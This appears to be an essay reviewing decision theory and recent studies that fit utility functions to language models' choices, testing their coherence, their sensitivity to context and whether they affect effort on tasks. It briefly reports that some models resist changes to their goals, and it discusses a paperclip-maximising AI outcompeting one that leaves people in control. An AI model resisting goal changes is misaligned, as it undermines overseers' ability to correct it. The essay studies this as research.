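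The ideal of maximising expected utility can also reinforce itself, because people who learn that rational agents do this may try to do it, get better at it and teach others. Salamon wonders whether some language models resist changes to their goals because they are likewise imitating human predictions about AI, rather than because any intelligent mind must behave this way. People who admired a different ideal might get better at that instead. Salamon observes that people historically often acted on friendships, roles and traditions even when this worked against their stated goals.

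Salamon's main example of another form is an economy, an idea she credits to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. An economy has no fixed utility function, because its members want different things and their influence changes as they gain and lose money. It can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose Ann has £110 and wants the town to build a library, while Ben has £100 and wants a stadium. If each spends everything on the project they prefer, the library wins. Now suppose there is a chance of a flood, and Ann, who fears it much more than Ben does, spends £40 on flood defences. If no flood comes, she has only £70 left for the library, so the stadium wins. Adding the same chance of a flood to both projects has reversed the town's choice, which violates independence.

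Yet economies often become better at getting things done. Salamon calls this only a possible example, because she knows of no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from invaders, thieves or people who seize its central bank. She knows of no such account for a VNM-agent either. The agent would have to prevent parts of its own mind from acquiring new goals and taking over, and she compares such a takeover to cancer.

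Oliver Habryka replied that the usual arguments about exploitation still give any mind a good reason to be consistent. He would not pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back, unless he really liked riding in taxis. He does not need to know his utility function to see that the journey would be a waste. He thinks the requirement is just to avoid choices that others could exploit, which many kinds of mind could do without calculating utilities. Another participant objected that this is circular, because whether the round trip is a waste depends on what Habryka cares about. Habryka seems to concede this by making an exception for people who enjoy taxis.

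Salamon answered that applying the theorem to a real mind requires further assumptions, such as that the mind can prefer whatever it likes without consequences. A ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power, and a person who adopts ethical principles may gain friends and resources that a pure maximiser could not get. The theorem also leaves out the effort of keeping a mind's parts under control. A company that hires brilliant young scientists has to pay extra to make sure they never disrupt its plans. Habryka agreed that independence was a real issue but thought the axioms could accommodate everything else. That seems right about the axioms, since the outcomes could include losing power or gaining friends. But including them makes the utility function much more complicated and weakens the case that pressure from exploitation alone will determine how a mind develops.

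Several other participants took this middle position, accepting that the threat of exploitation pushes minds towards consistency but thinking that other pressures also shape them, perhaps more strongly. A mind made of parts, or one that belongs to a larger group, may have to treat the parts or the other members fairly to keep their cooperation. In an example from Garrabrant, a couple lets one partner have their way partly to make up for situations in which the other would have had theirs, even though those situations never arose. This violates the independence axiom, but it may help keep the couple together.

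Participants agreed less about what should replace the VNM ideal. One expected researchers to find a single elegant theory, as Darwin did for biology. Salamon thinks there could be several, because evolution has produced eyes, sonar and a sense of smell, which serve some of the same purposes in different ways.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised the problem of competition. If one AI cares only about the number of paperclips in the distant future, and another cares about that and about leaving people in control, the first will produce more paperclips, other things being equal. Byrnes acknowledges that this is true almost by definition, because he measures success by influence over the distant future. Salamon doubts that this argument settles which kind of mind will spread. A mind that wants only to explore one branch of mathematics might need discoveries from many others. Since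 supervising researchers takes a lot of effort, it might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general and letting them work on whatever interests them. If it succeeded, it would fill the world with minds that do not share its goal.

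## Utility functions fitted to language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let researchers test these ideas on an agent that nobody gave a utility function. Developers train a model to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Nobody ever writes down how good a free kayak is compared with a fall in global poverty, but a researcher can ask the model to choose between them. A model can make a hundred thousand comparisons, whereas people found 36 comparisons of holiday packages tiring. The model makes each comparison with no record of the others, so any consistency in its answers does not come from remembering earlier choices.

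### From answers to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The answers are stated preferences, because choosing an outcome did not bring it about.

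The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time and be recorded as having no preference. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers began with a random selection and fitted Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome an average utility and a variance. They then asked about more pairs, favouring outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, and refitted Thurstone's model. After several rounds, they checked how well the utilities predicted answers they had not used in the fitting.

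The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, whose preferences also contained fewer cycles. Answering by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow, although many of their graphs rank models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, instead of by size.

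Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities fitted with Thurstone's model matched utilities derived from lotteries. They included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when a lottery's description left out the probabilities. For example, the fitted utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the expected utility over the possible candidates.

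A linear formula could also predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the description. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. The mentalistic reading of utility needs evidence of this kind, but the formula only shows that information about utility is present in the activity. To show that a model uses this information, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the model's answers changed.

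### Seven versions of the same outcome

A utility function might fit a fixed list of outcomes but fail on slight variations of them. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession might run from the deepest to the mildest. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and 100 remained after people and another model checked them.

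The researchers compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are consistent, the ladder's statement should win at least as often at each higher rung. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 sequences of seven win rates, and its score was the share of sequences that never went down. Here are the scores of six models with and without reasoning, which means writing out their working before they answer:

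| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4-Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model's values more coherent. This explanation is a guess, but the results are evidence against a simple link between size and coherence. Reasoning made all three GPT models more coherent but made GLM-4.5 less coherent.

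When GPT-5.4 compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it chose the higher, better one about 99 per cent of the time. So if it also chose the fourth rung over some other statement, and that statement over the fifth rung, its preferences formed a cycle.

These results conflict less with *Utility Engineering* than they seem to, because a single drop makes a whole sequence fail. If the six steps of a ladder were independent, a score of 74.3 per cent would mean that each step went in the right direction about 95 per cent of the time, and 58.6 per cent would mean about 91 per cent. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts are also rarely as close in utility as neighbouring rungs, and Thurstone's model itself predicts that most cycles will occur among options of nearly equal utility.

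The score also has the weakness that a model would pass if it rejected every rung in favour of the other statement, because a flat sequence never goes down. Those choices might be coherent if the other statement concerned something much more important, but they hardly test whether the model responds to the rungs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but Ajayi and colleagues detected an upward trend in only 58 per cent of its sequences with reasoning on, the lowest figure for any model. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning had an upward trend in 86 per cent of its sequences but one of the lowest scores. This weakness doesn't undermine the comparison between GPT-5.4-Mini and GPT-5.4, because Mini's sequences also showed upward trends more often.

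### The setting of the question

In *Utility Engineering*, the fitted utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into seven languages, altered the capitalization or put unrelated text before them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead, having five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no particular task. Each model gave 122,500 answers.

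The broad ranking was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, for example, and money above debt. But on average 61 per cent of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings, so testing the model only in a neutral setting would not have revealed this.

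Ordinary rewording does not seem to explain such shifts. In a companion test, Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries by qualities such as beauty and democracy. Changing the setting made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording did so in 3 of 30.

It is less clear that the models' preferences changed. A video script is written for the user to say, so the model may choose what it expects such a person to say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's guess about what the user expects. Either way, predicting the answers requires taking the setting into account. We could count "a death averted, in a school essay" as a separate outcome, as we did with Maurice's holidays. But with five settings we would need 250 utilities instead of 50, and we still could not use them to predict what the model will choose in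 a sixth.

### Rankings and amounts

The most striking numbers in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. The fitted utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o imply that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate is the number of American lives, N, that has the same utility as one Japanese life. Suppose the utility of N lives in a country is a × ln N + b, where a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan. The utilities are equal when 0.5 × ln N = 1.15, which makes N about 10. If b were only 0.8 higher for Japan, N would be about 5.

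A modest change in utility can halve the exchange rate. With variances of 0.5, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life about 87 per cent of the time if the utility gap is 1.15, and about 79 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.8, so it favours the Japanese life in both cases. It therefore takes much less evidence to show that GPT-4o tends to favour the Japanese life than to show that the rate is ten to one.

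Trhlik and colleagues found that how much a model values one outcome relative to another varies between settings. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios are a different measure from the exchange rates between numbers of lives, and they become very unstable when the second outcome's utility is close to zero. Even so, the ranking of the outcomes was clearly more stable than the distances between their utilities.

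In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models' judgments of a person's preferences, not the models' own preferences. They gave a model a description of what someone wanted in a flight, a flat or a hotel room, then asked it directly how many dollars that person would pay. Some software already uses answers like these to choose on a person's behalf.

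Suppose the model estimates that the nurse would pay at most $200 for a plain hotel room and $260 for one with a view, and the hotel charges $150 and $180. The plain room would be worth $50 more to her than it costs, and the room with a view $80 more. She should prefer the room with a view, and the hotel could raise its price by $30 before she became indifferent. If the model is asked directly how much that price would have to change to make her indifferent, and it gives a $20 decrease, then no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

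Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions of these two kinds, 15 times each, and looked for the dollar values that best fitted the average answers. No model's answers were consistent overall. The typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and flats, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, the direct comparison disagreed with the separate valuations in 42 to 88 per cent of cases, but the two methods clearly favoured opposite choices in only 2 to 13 per cent.

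The test assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to the person at every price. It also includes no human answers, so it can't show which of a model's estimates is right or whether people would do better. They might not, because the prices Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants put on bets also conflicted with their choices.

Asking for amounts therefore explains part of the disagreement between the studies, since a model can rank options fairly consistently without being consistent about how much it prefers one to another. It does not explain the failures on the ladders, where the models only had to choose between options.

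### Habits learned from text

The oldest of these studies, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 faced 25 budgets, as participants did in the Dutch experiment, and divided 100 points in each between two goods whose prices varied. The goods were one of four pairs: two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for someone else, or meat and tomatoes. GPT-3.5 made the 25 choices 100 times for each pair.

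The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how closely choices from budgets fit a utility function, with 1 being a perfect fit. The language model's choices averaged at least 0.997 for every pair of goods, while those of a sample of 347 Americans averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test was demanding, because 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which choices must satisfy to fit a utility function.

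Chen and colleagues then stated prices as the number of points that one unit cost, instead of the number of units that one point would buy. The budgets were the same, but GPT-3.5's averages fell to between 0.70 and 0.90. When the model had to choose from 11 options on each budget line, the averages were between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores also fell, but by less.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have fallen back on phrases common in its training text. With unfamiliar prices, it tended towards an even split, and with a list of options it tended to take the first or last, as in "all or nothing". But neither habit alone would produce a low score. Someone who always spends half the points on each good passes GARP perfectly, because an even split maximises the product of the two quantities, and so does someone who always puts everything into the same good. GPT-3.5 must have switched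 between habits or applied them unevenly.

So a high score does not rule out imitation. Under the original wording, GPT-3.5's fitted preferences imply that it spent more points on whichever good was cheaper rather than splitting them evenly, but it may have learned this from text about sensible shopping. Imitation might also explain why the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If most writers agree that saving more lives is better, a model that reproduces what they write will rank such outcomes consistently.

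On this view, models should be less consistent where writers disagree. Ajayi and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Scores were lowest on religion and personal freedom and highest on the survival of life and species, but the final set contained only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. Imitation would not make a utility function useless, because a forecaster can use a regularity without knowing its source.

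*Revealed Rationality* proposes using tests like these in training. A developer would generate choice problems, collect a model's answers and calculate a penalty for inconsistency. For budgets, the penalty would be 1 minus the CCEI. For probabilities, it would be the largest guaranteed profit, per pound staked, that someone could make from the model with a Dutch book.

This method is appealing because nobody has to supply correct answers. By Afriat's theorem, if a model's choices from budgets pass GARP, some increasing utility function fits them. The essay proves that drawing prices at random avoids cases where choices violate GARP but still have a CCEI of 1. It also proposes describing the same problem in several ways and counting the inconsistencies, which would detect the effect of rewording prices on GPT-3.5.

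The proposal includes proofs but no experiments, so what a model would learn is still unknown. A model could, for example, reduce the penalty to zero by splitting every budget evenly. The essay acknowledges that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible aims, and it recommends the penalties only as an addition to other training. It also suggests giving the model a role for each set of questions and testing consistency only within that role. A model could then pass with one utility function as a forecaster and another as a shopper.

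### Whether the utilities affect what a model does

The preferences discussed so far all come from answers to questions about what a model, or a person it has read about, would choose. If the mentalistic reading is right, the utilities should also show up in other behaviour, such as how hard a model works.

Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, though the answers are still stated preferences. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also retrained Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but the share of open questions in which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per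 cent.

Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) designed a stricter test. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. Each domain had between 136 and 168 options. On comparisons not used in the fitting, the utilities predicted the models' choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and accuracy was at least 0.889 for every model in every domain.

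Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve because the options in three of the domains also varied in the number saved, and the models almost always ranked saving more above saving fewer of the same group. Knowing only that would have been enough to predict many of the answers. But the policies had no such numbers, and the average accuracy there was still 0.921.

Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translate passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was the best. To produce each pair of pieces, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without being told about the outcomes. They saw each pair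 in both orders, and the majority decided. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and domain, and 8,400 in all.

If the utilities acted as incentives, the work for high-ranked outcomes should have won more often. It won 51.2 per cent of the pairs that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks to test other changes to the prompt:

| Versions compared | How often the first version won | 95% confidence interval |
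|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for the best possible work, no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of the seven models and four tasks, while a high-ranked outcome did so in none. The plea also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two words.

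The results rule out several simple explanations. The plea improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. The judges could detect differences in quality. The models did no better on the essays when they could reason first, so a lack of time to consider the outcome does not seem to be the problem. A larger gap in utility did not reliably produce a larger effect, although work for high-ranked outcomes won most often (57.3 per cent) in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. A promise to save 1,000 people led to no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

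Other explanations are harder to exclude. A model, like many people, might not believe that a sponsor will save 1,000 lives for the best essay. The harmful outcomes did affect quality, so the models didn't simply ignore the sponsor, but Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Developers also want an assistant to translate equally well whoever benefits, so training may have made the quality of its work independent of how it ranks outcomes. The experiment did not include the most advanced models of the time, and the confidence interval does not rule out a small effect.

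Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not "desires" of the kind that motivate animals. That seems right for effort on writing tasks, but effort is only one kind of conduct. They cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

A good fit shows that a short list of numbers can summarise many answers. For the countries domain, 150 average utilities and their variances summarise 11,175 comparisons, and they predicted about 93 per cent of the answers that Zhou and Ackerman had set aside. Researchers have to test separately how well the list predicts each other kind of behaviour. On present evidence, it might help someone guess which charity a model will recommend, but not how well the model will write that charity's grant application.
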